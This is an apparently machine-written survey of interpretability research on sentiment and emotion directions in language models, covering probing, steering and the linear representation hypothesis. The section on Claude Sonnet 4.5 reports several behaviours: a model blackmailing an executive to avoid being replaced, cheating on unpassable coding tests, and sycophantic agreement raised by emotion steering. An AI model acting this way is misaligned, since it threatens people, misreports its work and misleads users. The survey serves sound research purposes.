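Most studies place sentiment in the middle layers. In the swapping experiments, directions from template reviews worked best on real reviews when taken from layers near the middle. This counts against the idea that the direction only reflects the positive or negative words in the embedding table. Henry measured the distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the spread within each group. For sentiment, this ratio peaked at layer 10 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and at layer 24 of 48 in GPT-2-XL. Of the study's seven concepts, sentiment was the only one that never had more than one peak.

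The answer also depends on which tokens the researchers read. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of three Llama models. Linear probes on the last token of a film review reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Combining the activations of all tokens worked better, especially on IMDB reviews, where accuracy in the smallest model rose from 90.1% to 94.0%. It also made the choice of layer less important. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on all tokens scored 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, while the best result for the last token alone came at layer 14. This is probably because the sentiment of individual words is already present at their own tokens in early layers, but attention takes several layers to move it to the last token.

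The smallest model could not make full use of this information when prompted to classify the same reviews. It was right 72.1% of the time, whereas a probe on its tenth layer was right 94.5% of the time. In the largest model, the gap was only about three percentage points.

Palit and colleagues place sentiment much later. In their tests, the score of positive reviews rose most steeply at layer 21 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and at the last of 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B. Sentiment could still be easy to read from the middle layers despite a sharp late rise. Their probe's accuracy of only 63.0% at Llama's last layer is harder to explain, since Di Palma's group found about 90% in the middle layers of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two groups used different kinds of classifier as well as different layers, so the figures reflect the methods as much as the model.

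Positive and negative sentiment might also arise at different layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) copied activations from sentences about being accepted into or rejected from a PhD programme into a run on a neutral sentence about the same programme, one layer at a time. In three small models, activations from the bad-news sentences had the largest effect 14–27% of the way through the layers, and those from the good-news sentences 53–66% of the way through. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough to register early, while good news needs more context. If so, a difference of means may combine two processes that happen at different layers.

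But most of the "negative" words in the measure are neutral. It compares the model's scores for words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled" with its scores for "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" suits bad news, so the experiment may have measured warmth as much as positivity.

### What else gets into the direction

The largest measured contamination comes from a component of the activations with no known connection to style or meaning. Khan and colleagues built a positive-negative direction from comments labelled with emotions, subtracting the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust from the average for joy, love, excitement and gratitude. They compared it with a direction built from positive and negative tweets. In the smaller Qwen model the cosine was 0.076, so the two directions had almost nothing in common. They then found that a single component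 accounted for 99.74% of the variation in activations on neutral comments. After they removed this component from the emotion-based direction, the cosine rose to 0.717. In the larger model it rose from 0.166 to 0.664.

Khan's group does not identify the component. One candidate is text length, because the first token in models like these often has an enormous activation, which counts for more in the average of a short text. The component also weakened steering. Only the corrected direction moved the model's verdict more than all 50 random directions did. On tweets, the correction barely changed probe accuracy, which was 88.7% with the eight uncorrected emotion scores and 88.0% with the corrected ones. Because a trained probe can combine the scores so that a shared error cancels, high accuracy is no evidence that a direction is free of such errors.

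Researchers have measured tone more carefully than any other contaminant. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event appears with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, from specialists to children, for a total of 3,536 texts. Subtracting a negative text's activation from that of its positive counterpart holds event and tone constant.

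When these differences were averaged over many new events, the result closely matched the direction from the training events, with a median cosine of 0.95 or more in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But for a typical single pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the difference's squared length. If the share is 20%, removing the direction leaves √0.8, or about 89%, of the original length.

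Du and colleagues could tell from the remainder which tone a pair was written in, with an accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above a strict baseline with shuffled labels. They also built directions for tone, with the sentiment part removed, and used them to steer Llama. Judges chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the text kept the required good or bad outcome in 98.7% of cases. Tone and positivity are therefore at least partly separable in the model. Tone averages out in a balanced data set like this one, but in ordinary reviews, where praise may be more enthusiastic and complaints more formal, it would become part of the positivity direction, like the third number in the worked example.

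Politeness is similar to formality but not the same, since a review can be casual and kind or formal and scathing. Du's group did not vary politeness separately, so we don't know how much it contributes to a positivity direction.

Researchers have also argued about intensity more than they have measured it. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) objects that a direction fitted to positive and negative labels mixes pleasantness with arousal, the difference between calm and intense. It instead averages the activations for each of nine emotions and takes the line along which these averages differ most. This may reduce the problem, but that line could still include some arousal. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Du's data, where the model's activations clearly differed between enthusiastic and restrained texts. A positivity direction may also include correctness. *A Unified Representation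 Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) derives its positive-negative axis from 80 words, among them "correct" and "incorrect", which express a verdict more than a feeling.

A sentiment direction may partly capture the style of reviews, because so many studies rely on film reviews. Palit's group broke their sentiment probe's score down into contributions from learned features. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was equally active on favourable and unfavourable reviews, so they interpreted it as a marker of film-review language. That interpretation is uncertain because they describe the same feature in their toxicity analysis as one for expletives and slurs. Another feature responded to superlatives, including those in proper names. A direction that relies on it would score a company higher for having "best" in its name.

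Topic, in contrast, does not seem to explain the models' reactions to good and bad news. Each pair in Venkatesh's test had an acceptance and a rejection for the same programme, and the model had to lean positive for the acceptance and negative for the rejection. The three models did so for 69%, 80% and 85% of the pairs. Venkatesh compares this with a chance level of 50%, but random guessing would meet both conditions only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than that comparison suggests. However, the test measures only the models' output, and a direction computed from badly matched texts can still pick up their topics.

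Negated praise, as in "not a good film", tests whether the direction follows the meaning or just the words. Tigges's group tried 27 examples of negation in GPT-2 small, most of them with negative words, such as "You never fail". Between layers 1 and 10, the score at the negated word switched between positive and negative in 89% of cases for difference of means and in all cases for logistic regression. The median size of the change was only 45% for difference of means, about half the figure for logistic regression. Negation seems to take effect in fairly early layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) finds the strongest effects around layers four and five, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that later layers play little role in Llama-3.1-8B. A positivity score from the first few layers may therefore be positive for "not good".

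When the negation comes after the praise, as in "Good is not the word I would use", the activation at "good" cannot reflect it at any layer. An average over the whole sentence still includes the uncorrected score at "good", and a score taken at the final full stop depends on how well the model has summarised the preceding words.

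## Love and other emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, a way of steering a model without labelled texts, and used it to make an early direction for love from two words. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the largest GPT-2 as separate prompts and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at an early layer. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model read "I hate you because". The steered model continued with a declaration of love, whereas the unsteered model had continued with an insult.

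The vector clearly changed the output, but that is weak evidence that it represents love specifically. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in how positive they are, and the subtraction keeps that difference. A vector for general pleasantness might have had the same effect. To separate love from pleasantness, researchers need to compare love with other pleasant things and use many more examples than one pair of words.

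### 171 directions from 205,200 stories

Sofroniew and colleagues made a much broader comparison in their April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a neighbour's dog that keeps escaping. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of emotion and topic, for a total of 205,200 stories, including 1,200 for "loving". They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

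The five sample stories for "loving" cover several kinds of affection. A man gets up early to see a neighbour's dog, another packs his partner's lunch, and a father follows his child to Rubik's cube competitions. A student thanks a mentor, and someone plans a scavenger hunt for two friends. Because the "loving" direction is an average over stories this varied, it can't show whether romantic love and a parent's devotion have something in common in the model.

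The researchers recorded Claude's activations as it read the stories. They averaged them from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and computed a difference of means:

loving direction = average over the loving stories − average over all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share, such as the style of Claude's fiction. It should also remove most of the effect of topic, since the stories for every emotion covered the same topics. It does not remove pleasantness, because love is more pleasant than the average emotion on the list.

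Activations along these directions still sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran Claude on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the top principal components that accounted for 50% of the variance in those activations, and removed them from every emotion direction. Khan's group made a similar correction to their positivity direction, where it mattered a great deal. For the emotion directions, it reduced fluctuations from token to token, but the main findings were the same without it.

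### Do the directions track emotion concepts?

The researchers first ran the directions over a large collection of documents and confirmed that each was most active on passages linked to its emotion. They also tested them on the twelve prompts that evoke an emotion without naming it, and the intended emotion's direction generally responded strongly. This is encouraging, but a direction that only followed vocabulary might do well too, because a prompt about a dead dog contains many words that often occur near "sad".

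Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also varied a single number in a prompt. In one template, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. They report that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" direction became less active. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed, but in later layers "terrified" was more active for the larger dose. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the direction must reflect the danger and not the user's mood. This is the study's best evidence that the directions depend on meaning, since a list of typical fear words would score both versions about the same.

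The arrangement of the directions also resembles how people rate emotions. The first principal component, the line along which the directions vary most, accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions on this line correlate with the pleasure ratings at r = 0.81, accounting for about 66% of the variation in those ratings. The second component accounts for 15% of the directions' variance and correlates with ratings of arousal, or intensity, at r = 0.66, accounting for about 44% of the variation in those ratings. Sofroniew's group does not find this surprising and expects that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show something similar. The match with human ratings is therefore a sanity check, and only weak evidence that Claude has learned anything beyond how people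 use the words.

The researchers also tested whether steering with emotion directions changes Claude's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activity along the "blissful" direction correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activity along "hostile" at −0.74. The researchers then steered with one direction at a time while Claude read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 directions, the effect of steering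 correlated at 0.85 with how well each direction had predicted preferences beforehand.

Some of the change in preference may come from Claude misreading the options. The steering strength was 0.5, half the average length of an activation, and Claude's descriptions of the activities suggest that it partly lost track of them at that strength. When steered towards "blissful" at 0.3, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity", but at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about brightening someone's day. Valence, the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, also explains much of the pattern, since the more pleasant an emotion was, the better its direction predicted what Claude preferred (r = 0.76). The experiment is therefore good evidence for a usable direction of pleasantness, but weaker evidence for 35 separate emotion concepts.

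Better evidence for separate concepts comes from a test in which Claude works as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of only 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. Pleasantness can't explain all of these results, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

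These results indicate that Claude has a concept of desperation and uses it. This is different from feeling desperate, just as a novelist can write a desperate character while feeling fine. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about whether Claude feels anything, but they do describe it as having "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that sorting situations and shaping outputs is only a small part of what emotions do.

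### What "loving" responds to

The token list for "loving", with "treasure" and a heart near the top, suggests affection. The activity of "loving" in conversations is harder to interpret. It was active before Claude's reply to all twelve implicit prompts, even the one about a break-in, so the researchers tried eight more prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. They compared activity at the end of the user's message with activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

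"Loving" rose substantially between these two points in all eight cases. One user had lost a job after fifteen years, and another had ignored chest pains for weeks, so a caring reply would make sense. But another user only complained about a boring sales report, and another had learned that honey never spoils, and neither needs much care. Part of the rise may be a fixed amount that occurs whenever Claude starts to answer. Measuring the rise for requests such as unit conversions would show how large that amount is.

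Across all the emotion directions, activity at the colon correlated at 0.87 with activity during the first 20 tokens of Claude's answer, compared with 0.59 for the end of the user's message. This supports the view that "loving" reflects the coming reply more than what the user expresses.

Within replies, the "loving" direction is more selective. When a user writes that everything is terrible, it is most active on phrases that acknowledge the user's difficulty. When a user is suicidal, it is active where Claude expresses concern, while "desperate" is active on the urgent appeals to call a crisis line. In one case, Claude reasons about how to help a user who sent confused technical requests. "Loving" is below zero for most of the businesslike reasoning and positive only where Claude plans to be patient and kind. Claude is trying to help throughout, which counts against reading "loving" as a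 direction for helpfulness.

Comparing the final model with the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, helps narrow the meaning further. The researchers measured every direction at the colon on prompts, many of them emotionally difficult. The table gives the average cosine similarity for six of these directions.

| Direction | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 |
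| Compassionate | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Kind | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Infatuated | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 |

All of these values are small, so their order matters more than their size. "Loving" follows the same pattern as "compassionate" and "kind", unlike "happy", which fell below zero in the final model. "Loving" was nearly as active in the base model as in the final one, so training Claude as an assistant cannot be the main source of the warmth.

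The same division appears when the researchers sort the 171 directions into ten clusters. "Loving" is in a cluster with "compassionate", "grateful", "kind" and "sympathetic", while "infatuated" is in another with "heartbroken", "jealous" and "lonely".

The "love" direction is probably best described as representing affectionate care in the current stretch of text. Love for a person, a pet or a mentor would usually involve such care, and so would a kind word to a stranger. Activating on kindness to strangers therefore lowers the direction's precision if it is labeled "love", but not if it is labeled "care". The researchers named the direction after the word they put in the prompt, and a different name might fit it better.

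The "loving" direction also agrees poorly with its counterpart computed from a different kind of text. The researchers computed a second set of emotion directions from dialogues instead of stories and compared the two sets on the implicit prompts. The average R², the share of variation in one that the other accounts for, was 0.66, but it was much lower for "loving" and "calm". The researchers suggest that people may express these emotions differently in conversation than in stories. If so, neither "loving" direction covers the whole concept.

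### What steering with "loving" does

When the researchers steered Claude towards "loving" and had it complete "He feels", it described a man who was happy and proud of a drawing he had made. When it completed "I feel", it wrote of gratitude and warmth. For "I feel", steering raised the probability of "happy", "proud" and "inspired" as well as "loving", so the effect spread to other pleasant emotions. Steering did not bring in the content of the training stories. Claude still answered that it had no context for the question when asked what had just happened.

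The most important effect is on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please users even when that means being less accurate. In one test prompt, a user claims to paint disasters before they happen. Claude normally answers that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggests sealing a dated painting as a test. Steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings a gift, advised the user to paint hopeful scenes, and ended with a yellow heart. Steered away from "loving" by the same amount, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual.

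Across the sycophancy evaluation, steering towards "loving" increased sycophancy, and steering away from it reduced sycophancy but made replies harsher. The "loving" direction was also active without steering in the most accommodating parts of some replies. When a user described getting messages from a dead grandfather through flickering lights, its activation was high while Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave and fell as Claude began to explain how brains find patterns.

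"Happy" and "calm" also increased sycophancy, so the effect is not unique to love. All three may work by shifting the model towards pleasant, agreeable language in general. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism of this kind, lexical mediation, in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They steered two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1-8B along axes for pleasantness and intensity, which changed how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were. They argue that words typical of refusal and compliance lie in different regions of the space these axes form, so steering directly changes how likely each kind of word is.

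Lexical mediation fits the sycophancy results well but some of the other results less easily. In coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%, and in the example the researchers examined, Claude's reasoning contained no visible signs of desperation. Steering might still have made words such as "formula" or "shortcut" more likely, but then it would have acted more through the content of the task than through emotional language.

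### Layers, negation and whose emotion it is

In early layers, the directions mostly reflect the emotional tone of individual words, while in later layers they combine it with context. The researchers compared two prompts that describe a ten-year marriage as going either well or badly, then continue with identical sentences about an anniversary party. The early layers differed most at the word "good" or "hard" and barely differed over the shared description of the party, but the late layers still differed there. Just before Claude's reply, the "happy" direction was also much more active when the marriage was going well.

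Negation shows a similar change. In early layers, activity at the emotion word was similar whether the text described feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, activity had dropped to near zero in the negated text but remained high in the text without negation. As with positivity in GPT-2, a search for love in the first few layers would probably match "I don't love you".

A good measure of love also has to track who loves whom. When a sentence gave two people different emotions and then referred back to one of them, the direction for that person's emotion became active again, but only in later layers. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when needed instead of keeping it active at every token.

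To test whether Claude represents its own emotions separately from the user's, the researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed directions for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's. The speaker's directions were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and they stayed the same when both parties had generic names. They were nearly at right angles to the other party's directions, so Claude distinguishes the current speaker's emotion from the other party's, but the researchers found no directions reserved for Claude itself.

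For "loving", the two kinds of direction had quite different effects. When steered with the speaker's version after a simple greeting, Claude replied that it cared for the user. With the other party's version, it wrote about missing a woman who had once held it close. Among the speaker's emotion directions, the closest to the other party's "loving" were "grief-stricken" and "heartbroken", with cosines of 0.30 and 0.26. The researchers interpret this as compassion, although Claude's text reads more like mourning.

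### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion directions reflect whatever emotion matters for the current or upcoming phrase, whereas a person who receives terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers therefore looked for a direction that would show a speaker's underlying emotion at every token. They generated dialogues in which an introduction states how a character feels, varied how much the character's words reveal that feeling, and trained a logistic regression probe to recognise 15 emotions. They held out 10% of the data for testing.

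| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Guessing would give 6.7%, so the probe worked by the usual standard. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of natural documents, its scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the training data. One possible shortcut is the introduction, which names the emotion. Attention can carry that information to later tokens whether or not the model maintains an emotional state for the character. Held-out dialogues from the same generator would contain the same shortcut,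 so only a test on different text could reveal it.

A lasting state could still exist despite this negative result. The model could store it in a form that a linear probe misses, or leave it in the context and retrieve it through attention when needed. The second possibility would fit the sentences about two people, where each person's emotion reappeared when the text mentioned that person.

The researchers also computed directions from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, and these had little similarity to the original ones. The direction for hidden anger was active when people said they were not angry in situations where they might well be. Steering towards hidden sadness made a bereaved character insist that he was fine. The researchers call this emotion deflection. The same emotion label can therefore yield a direction for expressing the emotion or for denying it, depending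 on the method.

### Limits and criticism

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the stories are synthetic and that the directions probably still contain some features of that data. They add that Claude may have representations specific to itself that the method missed. They also don't think emotions have a special status in the model, since similar methods could find directions for hunger or physical soreness.

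*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) extends the first point, arguing that the method can't distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of situations that go with it. On this view, "desperate" would be a partial readout of a situation with few options and little time. The Tylenol test doesn't resolve this, because a larger dose changes both the situation and the appropriate emotion. The shared topics help somewhat, since calm and desperate stories can both begin with an eviction notice, but the later details still differ.

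Some of the study's other results favour the emotional reading. When users insulted Claude, it usually replied calmly. During the reply, the direction for hidden anger was active, while the ordinary "angry" direction stayed inactive. If the "angry" direction simply tracked situations that make people angry, an insult should have activated it. A broader situational reading could include how the speaker responds, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the emotional reading.

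Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tests a simpler explanation using static word embeddings, which represent each word with one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of all the words in each story, which discards word order and involves no language model. The stories came from an independent replication that used the same prompt for 12 emotions and discarded 493 of its 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion. On new topics, the averages identified the right emotion for 41–51% of stories, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even directions made from the emotion words alone, not from stories, were right for 28–33%.

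So banning the word "loving" from a story does not remove the words that usually surround love, and a direction that works on such stories may represent only vocabulary. This is a serious objection to the claim that decoding alone shows an emotion concept. It is less damaging to the study as a whole because, as Barenholtz accepts, averaged word vectors cannot explain the Tylenol result or the effects of steering. The comparison also used a small set of stories by a different model, so it does not show how much better Claude's activations would do on the same texts.

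### Replications in open models

Since Claude's activations are not public, other groups have repeated the work on models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original procedure most closely. It studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models and only nine stories per emotion, but compared stories by two writers.

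| Model | Correlation with pleasure | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two small models are the best across all layers and both sets of stories, which makes the results look stronger than they otherwise would. Still, the pleasantness axis replicates well. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar arrangement by pleasantness and intensity in another three open models.

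The evidence for arousal is weaker. In Hollowell's replication, the correlation of 0.67 appeared only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. Both models they tested exceeded 0.40 with stories by Gemma, but neither exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus, so the arousal axis is partly a property of the texts. They suggest that Gemma's stories may contain stronger cues of intensity, such as physical reactions.

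The layers where the pleasantness axis is strongest also differ between models. In Apertus, the axis appeared about halfway through and grew stronger, while in Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early and then largely faded, at least with the Apertus stories. A layer two thirds of the way through, where Sofroniew's group did most of its work, would be a good choice for Apertus but a poor one for Gemma-4-E4B.

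Hollowell's results also support part of Barenholtz's objection. In Gemma 2's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, the correlation with pleasure was already 0.48, while the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. The layers seem to add relatively little information about pleasure beyond what the words provide, and much more about arousal.

Hollowell also found problems with the common practice of judging a direction by the tokens that activate it most. In ordinary documents, at least 52% of the 171 directions peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The directions did activate across emotional passages as a whole, so they may still track the right content even though their peaks are misleading.

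Neither replication tested steering, and Sun's group steered along general axes instead of with single emotions. None of this work examines the "loving" direction closely, so nearly everything we know about it comes from one study by the company that trained the model.

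## Whether one direction is enough to capture a concept

Researchers who compute a direction for positivity or love assume that the concept corresponds to a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The "loving" direction from stories agreed poorly with the one from dialogues, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

### What the hypothesis says

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the idea into exact definitions. For them, a concept is anything about a text that can change on its own, such as whether it is about a man or a woman, or whether it is in English or French. They noticed that researchers were using "linear" for three different properties:

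- The difference between "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", and so on for all such pairs.
- A linear probe can read the probability of the concept from an activation.
- Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The first property leads to the second through the softmax. Each word has a vector in the unembedding matrix, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. The logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is the difference between their scores:

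log [P("queen") / P("king")] = activation · (vector for "queen" − vector for "king")

If all such differences point along one direction, the dot product with this direction measures the concept. Steering needs a direction in a different space, the space of activations, where the relevant pairs are contexts such as "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". If the differences between these pairs share a direction, adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and the French "roi". Park and colleagues prove both results, but only for the activation that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. The proofs also assume that a suitable direction exists, which only experiments can establish for a particular concept.

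Their analysis also gives a reason to be careful with cosine similarity. Suppose the directions for gender and language in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at a right angle. Now replace every word vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every activation (x, y) with (x, y − x). The dot products between word vectors and activations stay the same, because (a + b)x + b(y − x) = ax + by, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two directions are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angle between two concept directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

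Park's group proposes a way to measure angles that places concepts that can vary independently at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such right angles turn up almost everywhere, even where they should not. If so, finding them reveals little about a model's concepts.

The original definitions cover only concepts with a natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park's group extended them to concepts without one, such as whether a text is about an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts. Love probably needs the extended definitions, because it has no single obvious opposite.

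In practice, people who rely on the hypothesis make four claims: that a concept has a direction, that one direction is enough, that the direction is the same in every context, and that adding it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The positivity studies support the claim that a concept can have a direction, since five methods found similar directions. The other three claims are more doubtful.

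### Days of the week

The days of the week show why one direction may not be enough. Suppose we place Monday to Sunday at 1 to 7 on a line. Monday and Tuesday are then 1 apart, but Sunday and Monday are 6 apart, although they are also consecutive. Changing the order or spacing doesn't help, because a line has two ends and the week has none. With two numbers, the days fit on a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k goes at

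(cos(2πk / 7), sin(2πk / 7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Every day is now 0.87 from both its neighbours, and "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. A probe that read only the first number could not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for days of the week and months lay around a circle in calendar order. They did not count a two-dimensional pattern as a single feature if it split into two independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might.

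They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as guessing would.

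In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about months into "6+8=" made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, not a month. A group of 28 neurons in one layer computes these sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

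This is consistent with Engels's experiment. Any method of calculating the answer needs the starting day, so changing the day on the circle should change the answer. The circle seems to hold the input and, in late layers, the output, but the calculation between them happens elsewhere.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested a test for whether a model represents the days of the week as a continuous circle or as seven separate features. If it represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for the circle. Engels and colleagues had found a result of this kind, in which "very early" on a day shifted the activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next.

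In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found further support in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days. When they steered from one day to another along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they steered in a straight line between the same two days, the answers jumped between non-adjacent days. They also found curves for ages and letters of the alphabet, which are not cycles. For ages, the distance between the model's output distributions had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the curve and 0.36 with straight-line distance.

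Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The response was more like a staircase, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. They suggest that steering at layer 28 gave smooth results because that layer is so close to the output that steering there changes the word scores fairly directly.

The shift towards neighbouring days also replicated, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while the days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. A step of the same size off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

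When a prompt said that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, not towards a point between the two days. The evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. But weekdays are already distinct categories, and Gupta and colleagues note that other concepts, such as colours, might behave differently.

### Counting characters along a curve

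Text with a fixed line width is a better test case for a quantity with many values. To break lines correctly, a model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the line width and work out whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

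After the first layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence for a "character count" direction. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Both results can be true, much as you can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height above the floor, even though the steps do not lie on a vertical line.

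The model seems to benefit from the curve. A single line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart, and a separate perpendicular direction for every count would require 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that uses six. Attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, can also rotate the curve for the current count against the one for the line width, which would be impossible with a single line. The two curves then match best when a certain number of characters remain, which lets the model detect that the line is nearly full.

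The model also uses this representation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one example, they replaced the average for the true count of 42 characters with the average for other counts, and doing this in the six dimensions alone changed where the model broke the line.

Still, six dimensions are very few for a large model, and these shapes all lie within small linear subspaces. Engels's group calls its circles linear in that sense. Olah argues that the hypothesis combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale like vectors. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt if the first claim were false, but that many basic questions would reopen if the second were. Each point on a circle also has its own direction, so a probe for whether the day is Tuesday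 can still work well.

This is a good defence of vector arithmetic, but it requires giving up the claim that one direction is always enough. A positivity score from bad to good may need only one dimension, while love might need several, one for the strength of affection and others for its kind.

### When a direction fails in a new setting

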